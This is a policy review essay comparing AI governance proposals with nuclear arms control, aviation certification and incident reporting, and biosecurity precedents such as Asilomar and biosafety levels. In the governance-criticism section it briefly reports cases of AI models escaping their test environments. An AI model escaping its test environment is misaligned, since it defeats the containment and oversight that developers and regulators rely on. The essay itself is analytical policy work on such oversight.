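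Mauricio Baker is the most optimistic of the writers on verification in Hatz's review. After examining successes and failures in nuclear arms control, he argues that verification for AI might become no harder than problems inspectors have already handled. This depends on an agreement that concentrates on things inspectors can verify, such as chips, and on governments developing the technical methods and institutions in advance. This preparation takes years, so his argument favours starting before there is a treaty. Concentrating on what inspectors can verify also limits what the treaty could cover. Inspectors might confirm that nobody is running a very large training project, but they would learn much less about what people do with existing models.

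The critics doubt that chips are scarce enough to control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* concedes that one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on a single Dutch supplier of machines. But it cites reports of large-scale smuggling to China and expects Chinese firms to catch up eventually. The smuggling is stronger evidence against a coalition of suppliers acting alone than against inspection, since the present export controls operate without China's consent and no treaty inspectors are counting chips there. The record is less encouraging for model weights. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

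Verification can also affect how much a coalition agrees on. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws its first warning for AI from the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union differed only on how many inspections to allow each year to check suspicious tremors. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would allow three. They dropped the comprehensive ban and in August agreed to stop tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground testing continued. An AI treaty might similarly cover only large training runs in known data centres.

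### When nuclear-style control fits

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer argues that AI may suit a broad international structure like the nuclear one if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that governments can monitor and control. AI that poses little risk may suit looser governance like the internet's. If AI is dangerous but easily accessible, the governance of genetic engineering may be a better guide, and Vermeer advises caution about copying the governance of encryption.

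One model can move between these categories. While a developer is training it, a frontier model meets the condition about resources and depends on thousands of chips in a known place. Once the weights are public, acquiring the model costs almost nothing, and running it takes much less hardware. Nuclear-style control therefore fits much better before release than after. Potential coalition members disagree most about Vermeer's condition on serious risk, so they can use his comparison to decide whether to join only if they already accept that the danger is real.

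### The criticism of 2026 and earlier

The *Foreign Affairs* essay repeats three of the usual objections: AI's components are hard to trace, private companies build most of it, and it has uses in almost every part of the economy. It adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, and doubts that recent cases of models escaping their test environments will produce lasting pressure. It also questions how safe the nuclear order ever was. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

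The absence of a Hiroshima may matter less than the essay suggests. The Baruch Plan failed only sixteen months after the bombing, and the non-proliferation treaty came more than two decades later. A catastrophe can put control on the agenda without giving rivals a reason to accept the same terms. The objection about private companies is harder to answer. The founders of the nuclear regime could assume that governments signing a treaty controlled the relevant laboratories. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) respond by treating frontier laboratories as powerful actors in their own right, whose decisions about releasing models directly affect international risk. On that view, firms belong in an arms control coalition alongside states.

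Gibbons accepts part of the comparison and uses it to criticize the industry. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the president is elected and can be impeached, and the military can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer to investors. In the same War on the Rocks article, she discusses "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies depend on wide distribution, which makes such control harder, and she cites the Hugging Face breach as an example. She concludes that rules should bind every developer and that companies may have to delay releasing more capable models.

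Earlier critics drew other conclusions. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that AI development was too widely dispersed to contain and that governments should concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security centre CISAC, warned that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* predicted that even human-level AI would follow the path of earlier information technologies and recommended studying whether and how states had managed to control them.

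AI Frontiers adds that the bomb's value is binary, since even a crude one transforms a state's position, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. This difference weakens the case for a single threshold that no state may cross, but limits on particular capabilities remain possible. The article recommends relying on standards bodies and existing regulators, and its models include the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider domestic governance more urgent than any international framework.

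People who reject the nuclear analogy do not form a coalition either. Gibbons wants binding rules on all developers, AI Frontiers would work through established institutions, and the *Bulletin* article favoured norms. An observer who knows only that someone finds the comparison misleading can infer little about which safety measures that person would support.

### The opposite lesson from nuclear power

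Opponents of licensing can also draw on nuclear history, arguing that excessive regulation stopped the growth of a clean and useful technology. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s, only a handful a year after 1974, and none for decades after 1978. Rules that changed during construction forced builders to redo finished work, and each delay added interest to large loans. Utilities burned coal instead, and its air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Regulators answered for accidents at reactors but not for deaths from the coal plants that ran in their place. An AI licensing agency might be cautious for the same reason, since the public would notice an accident with an approved model but not a medicine that nobody discovered.

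Licensing explains only part of the decline. Reactor orders collapsed about four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to much stricter rules. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates made any large plant expensive. Construction costs also rose in France, where a state utility had strong government support, while South Korea seems to have lowered them by building the same design repeatedly. Fear of nuclear weapons also played a part. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power provides less than 10 per cent of the world's energy and that debates about it are closely tied to concerns about nuclear weapons. Anyone who wants AI's civilian benefits therefore has reason to worry about campaigns that present AI as a weapon, because they could make the public less willing to accept its ordinary uses.

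Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the agency because critics thought the two jobs conflicted. An AI regulator that also had a duty to help its country win the AI race would face a similar conflict.

Several authors in Hatz's fourth group look for rules that avoid both failures. Wasil and colleagues recommend "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that certain risks stay below limits fixed in advance. American radiation rules also require operators to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, and critics blame that open-ended standard for some of the rising cost. With a fixed limit, a developer knows when it has done enough, if someone can measure the risk. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable data for the catastrophes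 that supporters of a licence worry about.

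## Aviation history: what comparisons with aircraft safety show

Airliners are the standard example of a dangerous machine that licensing made safe without stopping the industry's growth. A passenger's risk of dying on an American airline is now below 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft and licenses airlines in the United States. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, notes that other kinds of flying have much weaker safety records. The FAA also regulates American private pilots, so having such an agency can't fully explain why airlines are so safe.

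### From the design to the flight

A manufacturer with a new airliner first needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. The manufacturer and regulator agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will prove that the design meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory tests or flight tests. The strictest rule requires the manufacturer to show that failures likely to destroy the aircraft are "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean less than once per billion flight hours.

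*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the AI counterpart, approval of frontier models before release. Examiners of AI models have no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion figure. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) want developers to document their safety measures and tests, borrowing partly from liability rules for aviation software. Good documents would help an examiner check a developer's claims, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of replacing established safety methods with ill-defined ones, and argues that AI models in defence systems should meet the risk thresholds that already apply there.

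After approving the design, the regulator approves the factory, and each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate. An airline needs a separate operating certificate covering its crews, maintenance and procedures.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares preflight checks to attestation, a verifiable statement about the system that is running, made for each deployment or even each query. Copies of a model are identical, so manufacturing quality matters less than it does for aircraft. The larger gap is in how models are operated, because business customers connect them to their own data and tools without a license like the one the FAA requires of airlines.

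When a fault appears in service, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, and owners must inspect or repair their aircraft or stop flying them. The regulator can reach every owner because all aircraft are registered. The AI counterpart would be a power to order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could comply within hours, much faster than airlines can repair a fleet. An order to fix an open-weight model would reach only some of its copies.

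### Accidents and near misses

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Congress saw the need to separate these jobs after a 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The Commerce Department investigated the crash even though its own navigation aids were under suspicion. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and litigants may not use its conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to withhold information.

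Pilots and controllers can also report their own mistakes. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports and removed the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if people report them within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

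AI has neither an independent investigation board nor a reporting system comparable to aviation's. Reporting to the public databases of AI incidents is voluntary, and the databases use different definitions of an incident. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) adds that reporters lack both standard formats and incentives to disclose. *Beyond Training* discusses the work of Chatzipanagiotis, who proposes improving incident reporting under the European Union's AI Act by separating it from liability and creating independent investigators.

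*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more detailed scheme that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and the life sciences. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose certain dangers. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure, and then find it coaching a user through an attack on an electricity substation. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model, and order all relevant developers to change their procedures.

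This definition covers near misses, as aviation's does. Airlines must report an in-flight fire to the NTSB even if nobody is hurt. Ortega prefers this definition to the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm, because a developer's staff may be unable to judge that quickly without an expert on call. He acknowledges that the definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. One remedy he suggests is for the agency to review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims.

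Under Ortega's scheme, the agency that investigates would also set the requirements, although Congress thought it necessary to separate those roles in aviation. The scheme also applies only after public release, so it would miss an accident during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face breach. His grounds for grouping aviation with the other sectors are rather weak. He argues that the worst events in each can kill thousands of people within months, but the deadliest aviation accident he cites, the 1977 collision at Tenerife, killed 583. He gets to thousands by counting the attacks of 11 September 2001, which type certification and near-miss reports were not designed to prevent.

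### Who wanted the rules

American aviation companies asked for federal regulation. In the early 1920s almost anyone could buy a surplus army aircraft and sell rides in it, and newspapers reported the crashes. Aircraft makers and airlines thought flying's reputation for danger would keep passengers and investors away. Insurers, who could not predict their losses, turned to Underwriters' Laboratories, a testing company. It began inspecting aircraft and registering pilots, but uninsured owners could ignore the scheme.

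The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, observed that aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Aviation companies also preferred one federal system to different rules in each state. Travelling pilots with old aircraft had the most to lose because they could least afford to comply.

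International flights also required common safety standards. In 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). States recognize each other's airworthiness certificates if the certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards, and a state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. ICAO does not certify aircraft. States enforce the system, mainly by refusing entry to airlines they consider unsafe.

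The coalition at Chicago held together partly because it agreed on technical standards and left most commercial rights, the most divisive subject, to later deals between pairs of countries. The United States wanted its airlines to compete freely on international routes, while Britain, whose airlines were weaker after the war, wanted to limit capacity. The Soviet Union stayed away and joined ICAO only in 1970, so the system grew for a quarter of a century without it.

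Hatz lists ICAO among the templates that scholars would combine in an international body for AI. An airliner has to land, which gives the receiving state a chance to stop it, whereas users can reach a foreign AI model over a network or download its weights. A state could still refuse an uncertified developer access to paying customers or data centres, but that would do little to stop free downloads. States would also need minimum standards to recognize, which they don't yet have for frontier models.

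Frontier AI developers share some of the incentives the aviation industry had in the 1920s. They prefer national rules to a different set in each state, and one company's accident can damage the reputation of all. Certificates might also help them sell to hospitals, banks and other cautious customers. However, they need public trust less urgently, because early airlines struggled to find passengers, while hundreds of millions of people already use advanced AI (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, *Public vs Private Bodies*, 2024).

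The two industries also differ in who gets hurt. A crash kills an airline's own customers and crew and destroys its property. *Frontier AI Auditing* credits aviation's safety record partly to this alignment of the industry's interests with the public's. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer. Insurers and courts could make developers pay for such harm, but insurers have little loss data for pricing a catastrophe. Developers therefore have more reason to support rules that reassure customers than expensive precautions that mainly protect outsiders.

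### How the aviation industry adopts AI

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined whether competition was leading aviation firms to neglect safety as they adopted AI. As *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarizes it, the study drew on interviews and did not find the expected race. Firms were using AI first for less critical tasks, such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes, and were not giving it full control of a flight. They also invested in testing and verification without prompting, and the industry was unusually open about its mistakes.

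Airlines have thin margins and had commercial reasons to automate, so Hunt's findings suggest that strong competition need not make firms careless, at least where regulators already demand very high standards. The findings do not show whether AI developers would behave similarly without such a regulator. Hunt also stressed that agreements on safety standards need to be reciprocal. The Chicago system is reciprocal in that a state accepts foreign certificates and expects others to accept its own.

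Aviation regulators are still working out how to certify machine learning. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's staged approach. The agency published its first usable guidance, for the lowest of three levels of automation, in 2021. A 2023 draft extended this to the second level, and the agency planned to issue guidance on full autonomy in 2028. An AI regulator could borrow the FAA's procedures now, but aviation does not yet have a finished method for certifying machine learning systems, which are mostly what an AI regulator would have to judge.

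### Reliability from testing or from long service

The one-in-a-billion requirement is too strict for anyone to confirm by test flights. Suppose a design has a constant rate of catastrophic failure, λ, for each hour of flight. The probability that it completes T hours without such a failure is

P = e^(−λT)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the failure-free period must be so long that a design with exactly that rate would get through it only 5 per cent of the time. This gives

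T = ln(20) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours.

One aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340,000 years. A test fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

Manufacturers combine the failure rates of components. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and either is enough to keep the aircraft flying, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. That figure is correct only if the failures are independent. The failure of a shared power supply, a maintenance mistake or an unforeseen condition could disable both at once.

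The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that such calculations and tests cannot explain why airliners are as reliable as they are. He attributes their reliability mainly to long service with designs that change slowly. Manufacturers learn from accidents, correct the faults and keep most of the design, so the lessons still apply to the next aircraft. Concorde, a radically different design with a small fleet, had no fatal crash in its first 24 years of passenger service, but a single crash in 2000 gave it one of the worst fatal accident rates of any airliner.

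AI developers change their products much faster than the aviation industry does. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model typically spent about seven weeks at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a single change to an air traffic system often has to go through several weeks of simulation without an incident before controllers use it.

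Many copies of a model can run at once, which makes the comparison with aircraft less one-sided. About 2.6 million copies running continuously would accumulate 3 billion hours in seven weeks. But those hours would be poor evidence about rare catastrophes if most users were drafting emails, if nobody noticed the serious failures, or if attackers later found new methods. Much of the experience might also not apply to a successor with different training and abilities.

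A developer doesn't have to retire a model when it loses the lead on an index. A regulator that accepted Downer's argument could therefore require power companies or hospitals to keep using an older model with a long record, while letting other customers use the newest one. That would do little about dangers that arise before release or from criminals using the latest model. Reducing those dangers would require slower changes at the frontier. Supporters of a licence and supporters of a slowdown can therefore both appeal to aviation. However, a developer that would gladly submit to a certification test might strongly oppose a limit on how often it could release a new model.

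### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, accept that regulators cannot audit AI as they audit aircraft, because a model's behaviour emerges from training and engineers cannot analyse it directly or compare it with a complete specification. They still want an expert agency modelled on those that succeeded in aviation and nuclear power, with consolidated authority and the power to issue licences, require disclosures about training data and models, and intervene rapidly. They also recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, and support research into AI designs that would make such proofs possible. Until that research succeeds, the agency would have to contain the risks of models it cannot fully check.

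Stein and colleagues examined who carries out audits in nine high-risk industries, using mostly American cases. They divided each audit into three stages, which were developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. Government bodies tended to do more of this work where third parties could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. Aviation scored high on these measures, and government was heavily involved at every stage. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could examine company governance, security and a model's performance on standard benchmarks, under public oversight.

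Auditing AI models would need a large staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 FAA employees do comparable work. Scaling that number by revenue to the American AI industry, then worth $25 billion, gives 600 to 900 employees. They call these figures rough. For the FAA estimate, they assumed that staff divide their time evenly among their division's tasks, and revenue is a poor guide to how many models need testing. The study describes who performs audits but does not measure how well the audits work.

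The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about the aviation arrangement that Stein and colleagues treat as a loose model. The FAA lacks the staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. For the MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines to a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and added software that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

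*Frontier AI Auditing* blames the 737 MAX crashes on excessive reliance on self-certification. Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. *Do coders need a code of conduct?* (Kattel, 2019) had already applied the lesson to AI, citing the crashes as a warning against letting the industry regulate itself. The crashes also complicate Downer's argument, since a long record with the older 737 gave little assurance about software that the older aircraft didn't have.

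Unlike Boeing's authorised staff, accredited private evaluators of AI would work for a separate company, but they could still depend on the developer for fees, future contracts and access to the model. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the developer to be lenient in the hope of further work. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. It would also need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad evaluation, and developers would have to report significant changes to the model after testing.

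AI evaluators might also hesitate to criticize a regulator or contradict its view of a model if it could revoke their accreditation without a hearing. The FAA appoints examiners and engineers who are not its employees. In *Amended Class Action Complaint FAA* (2026), former appointees allege that the agency dismissed them "for cause" without fair procedure, though the complaint gives only their side.

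### Certifying a model with no fixed use

An airliner's certificate covers a defined use, with limits on weight, altitude and speed, but a general-purpose AI model has no such limits. One customer may use it to write letters and another to search software for weaknesses, and no examiner could test every possible use. The boundaries of the AI market are also unclear. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* notes that marketing a drug brings it under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, and asks whether a company that develops AI only for internal use would be part of the AI market.

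A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by testing only for named dangers. It might require evidence that a model does not substantially help a novice carry out a cyberattack, without asking whether its legal advice is sound. Ortega describes one kind of test, in which researchers compare novices who have the model's help with novices who work alone. Approval would then mean only that the model had passed particular tests, and sellers should not present it as a general guarantee of safety.

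The reply is convincing for dangers experts can describe in advance, but weaker for unexpected ones. A model that passes its tests may also become dangerous when someone adds new tools or retrains it. A regulator could require new tests after major changes, as regulators do for aircraft, but only when a known company makes the changes.

Limiting certification to a short list of dangers would also affect who joins the coalition. Security officials and frontier developers could support tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons even if they disagreed about most other AI rules. Groups concerned with discrimination or copyright would gain little from such a certificate and might prefer European product-safety law, which attaches many duties to particular uses.

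## Biological research and weapons: what comparisons with biosecurity show

Biology comes into debates about AI in two ways. Some people see the rules for risky biological research, or the ban on biological weapons, as a template for governing AI. Others fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. A person can hold either view without the other. A virologist may want AI companies to block questions about pathogens without thinking that AI resembles a pathogen, and a campaigner who expects AI to escape human control may admire laboratory containment without worrying about biological weapons.

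The fear of AI-assisted weapons gives biosecurity experts and security agencies a reason to join AI coalitions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much models help beginners. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that mimic the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who had frontier models and the internet completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 who had the internet alone. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that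 models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate, and developers have since released much more capable models.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. The monkey virus could cause tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after other scientists worried that altered bacteria might escape. In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, and in July 1974 the committee publicly asked researchers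 everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) calls the result the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had just published a successful method for such work, signed the request even though it meant putting off their own experiments.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how research on recombinant DNA could resume. A few lawyers, journalists and government officials joined them. The scientists agreed to match precautions to the estimated hazard of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the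 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it paid for. A scientist who ignored them could lose a grant, but NIH had no such power over private companies.

Fear of punishment and legislation probably encouraged scientists' restraint. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists at the meeting recalls that his task was to explain how severely society would react if an organism escaped and caused harm. Grace, in a case study of the conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, discusses legal liability and possible legislation. Scientists liked governing themselves partly because it avoided a patchwork of federal laws, according to Harvard International Review's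 *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. They also gave up fairly little, since the moratorium lasted about seven months and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, when years of experiments had produced no sign of the feared harm.

The organisers kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Berg thought it succeeded because the participants confined themselves to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about.

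### From Asilomar to the pause letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference centre. The attendees produced the 23 voluntary Asilomar AI Principles. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that AI that can improve itself should be under strict controls.

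The comparison with 1975 is weakest on enforcement. Berg's colleagues depended on a public funder that could make their recommendations conditions of funding. Companies pay for most frontier AI themselves, so no funder could do the same for the principles. Blue and Hogan quote Berg's 2008 warning that scientists should settle rules with the public before corporate researchers dominate a field, because afterwards it will be too late. By that standard, the AI meeting probably came too late.

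In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The letter argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before, and its examples all came from biology: human cloning, changes to the human germline (which descendants inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer paused.

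Berg's committee had advantages that the institute lacked. It named particular experiments, and it was already planning the meeting at which scientists would decide whether to resume. Its members could also stop much of the leading work themselves. Quartz compares the committee to Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Hinton's departure gave his warning credibility but did not halt any training. A biologist who waited seven months might have lost a discovery to a rival, but an AI company that waited alone could also lose customers and investors.

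Support narrowed as the demands became more specific. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed the 2017 principles but did not sign the letter calling for a pause. Two months after the letter, Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, which did not call for a pause. Many people who wanted tougher regulation were not persuaded by the letter either. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that it exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from the companies' responsibility for present harms. The biological precedent did little to unite these critics with the letter's supporters, because they disagreed about what the danger was.

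Firms that want to regulate themselves can cite the Asilomar conference, and campaigners for a moratorium can cite the research halt that came before it. But the biologists halted their work to agree on rules under which they could continue, so their example offers little support for stopping frontier AI permanently.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In this dispute, gain-of-function research means making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, for example by helping them spread more easily. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014 there were several accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. The White House then stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza,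 SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers with other funding to pause theirs. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for weighing the risks and benefits of such experiments before funding them.

One group of scientists called for the pause because an accident could start a pandemic, while another defended the experiments as a way to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. AI companies make a similar argument when they say they have to build frontier models to learn how to make them safe. In both fields, critics reply that the researchers are creating the danger they want to study.

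For campaigners, the funding pause is a better precedent than 1974 in one respect, because a government imposed it without waiting for every scientist to agree. The government could act quickly because it funded the research. Withholding funding would have little effect on frontier AI, where the government would need a law or conditions in its contracts with developers. The pause also left privately funded and foreign laboratories free to continue, and NIH exempted some projects. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy.

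### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Member states may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory can therefore keep a deadly bacterium to make a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. No inspectorate checks whether states comply. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

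President Nixon had already given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value, so the United States had less reason to insist on inspection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. From 1995, member states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose commercial and defence secrets.

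The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in a chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, is more positive about bans of this kind. He finds that complete bans on a weapon have generally fared better than complicated rules about its use, and he counts the ban on biological weapons among the better ones. He notes that some bans succeed without verification because states fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. The Soviet programme fits this explanation poorly, since a state that cheats in secret has less reason to fear retaliation. Still, the convention seems to have established a norm, since even the Soviet Union denied its programme and no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons.

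An AI agreement of this type would suit states that want to condemn certain uses of AI but don't want foreigners in their data centres. It would also suit developers with trade secrets to protect. It would work best for uses that armed forces can do without, such as training a model specifically to design pathogens. It would be much weaker as a limit on advanced AI in general, which governments expect to be useful in almost everything they do. Purpose is also hard to judge from outside, because one training run can produce a model that helps design both vaccines and weapons. Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence avoids this difficulty by prohibiting a level of capability regardless of purpose, but inspectors would then have to measure capability.

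### How a graded scale works

Laboratories use four biosafety levels. Staff choose the level based on how easily an organism infects people, how ill it makes them, whether a treatment exists and what work they plan to do with the organism. Harmless strains of *E. coli* need only level 1, which is ordinary good practice. Hong's volunteers worked in a level 2 laboratory, where access is restricted and staff use protective cabinets when handling material that could splash or form a spray. Level 3, for germs such as the one that causes tuberculosis, adds controlled airflow so that air doesn't leak out of the room. At level 4, for Ebola and similar viruses, researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. Precautions are expensive, so laboratories reserve the heaviest ones for the work that needs them.

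Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on this system. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help people create biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

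| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff assess | An organism and the work planned with it | A model's dangerous capabilities |
| When they assess it | Before the work begins | At intervals during training, and before release |
| Evidence | Past infections, and experiments on the organism | Tests of the model, and forecasts about larger ones |
| Top of the scale | Level 4, with detailed requirements | ASL-4 and above, mostly undefined |
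| If the precautions are missing | The work should not start | Anthropic would pause development |

Biologists usually know which organism they are handling, but AI developers learn what a model can do only by training it. Anthropic's first policy therefore required the company to test models before they became dangerous. It had to test again whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, had grown fourfold. The tests had to leave enough buffer that a model with six times the effective compute should still be below the dangerous threshold. Effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still leave a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4).

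The fixed buffer works only if someone can predict what a model six times larger will be able to do. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it up because the science of testing was not mature enough for confident predictions. It admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). It also redefined the levels, which had described both models and safeguards, to describe only safeguards.

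The approach still spread. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content). Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that such company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Firms and lawmakers could agree that precautions should increase with danger before agreeing on how to measure danger or who should measure it.

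### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still uses ASL names for its existing protections, but for future models it now requires a strong argument that the risk is contained instead of fixed lists of controls.

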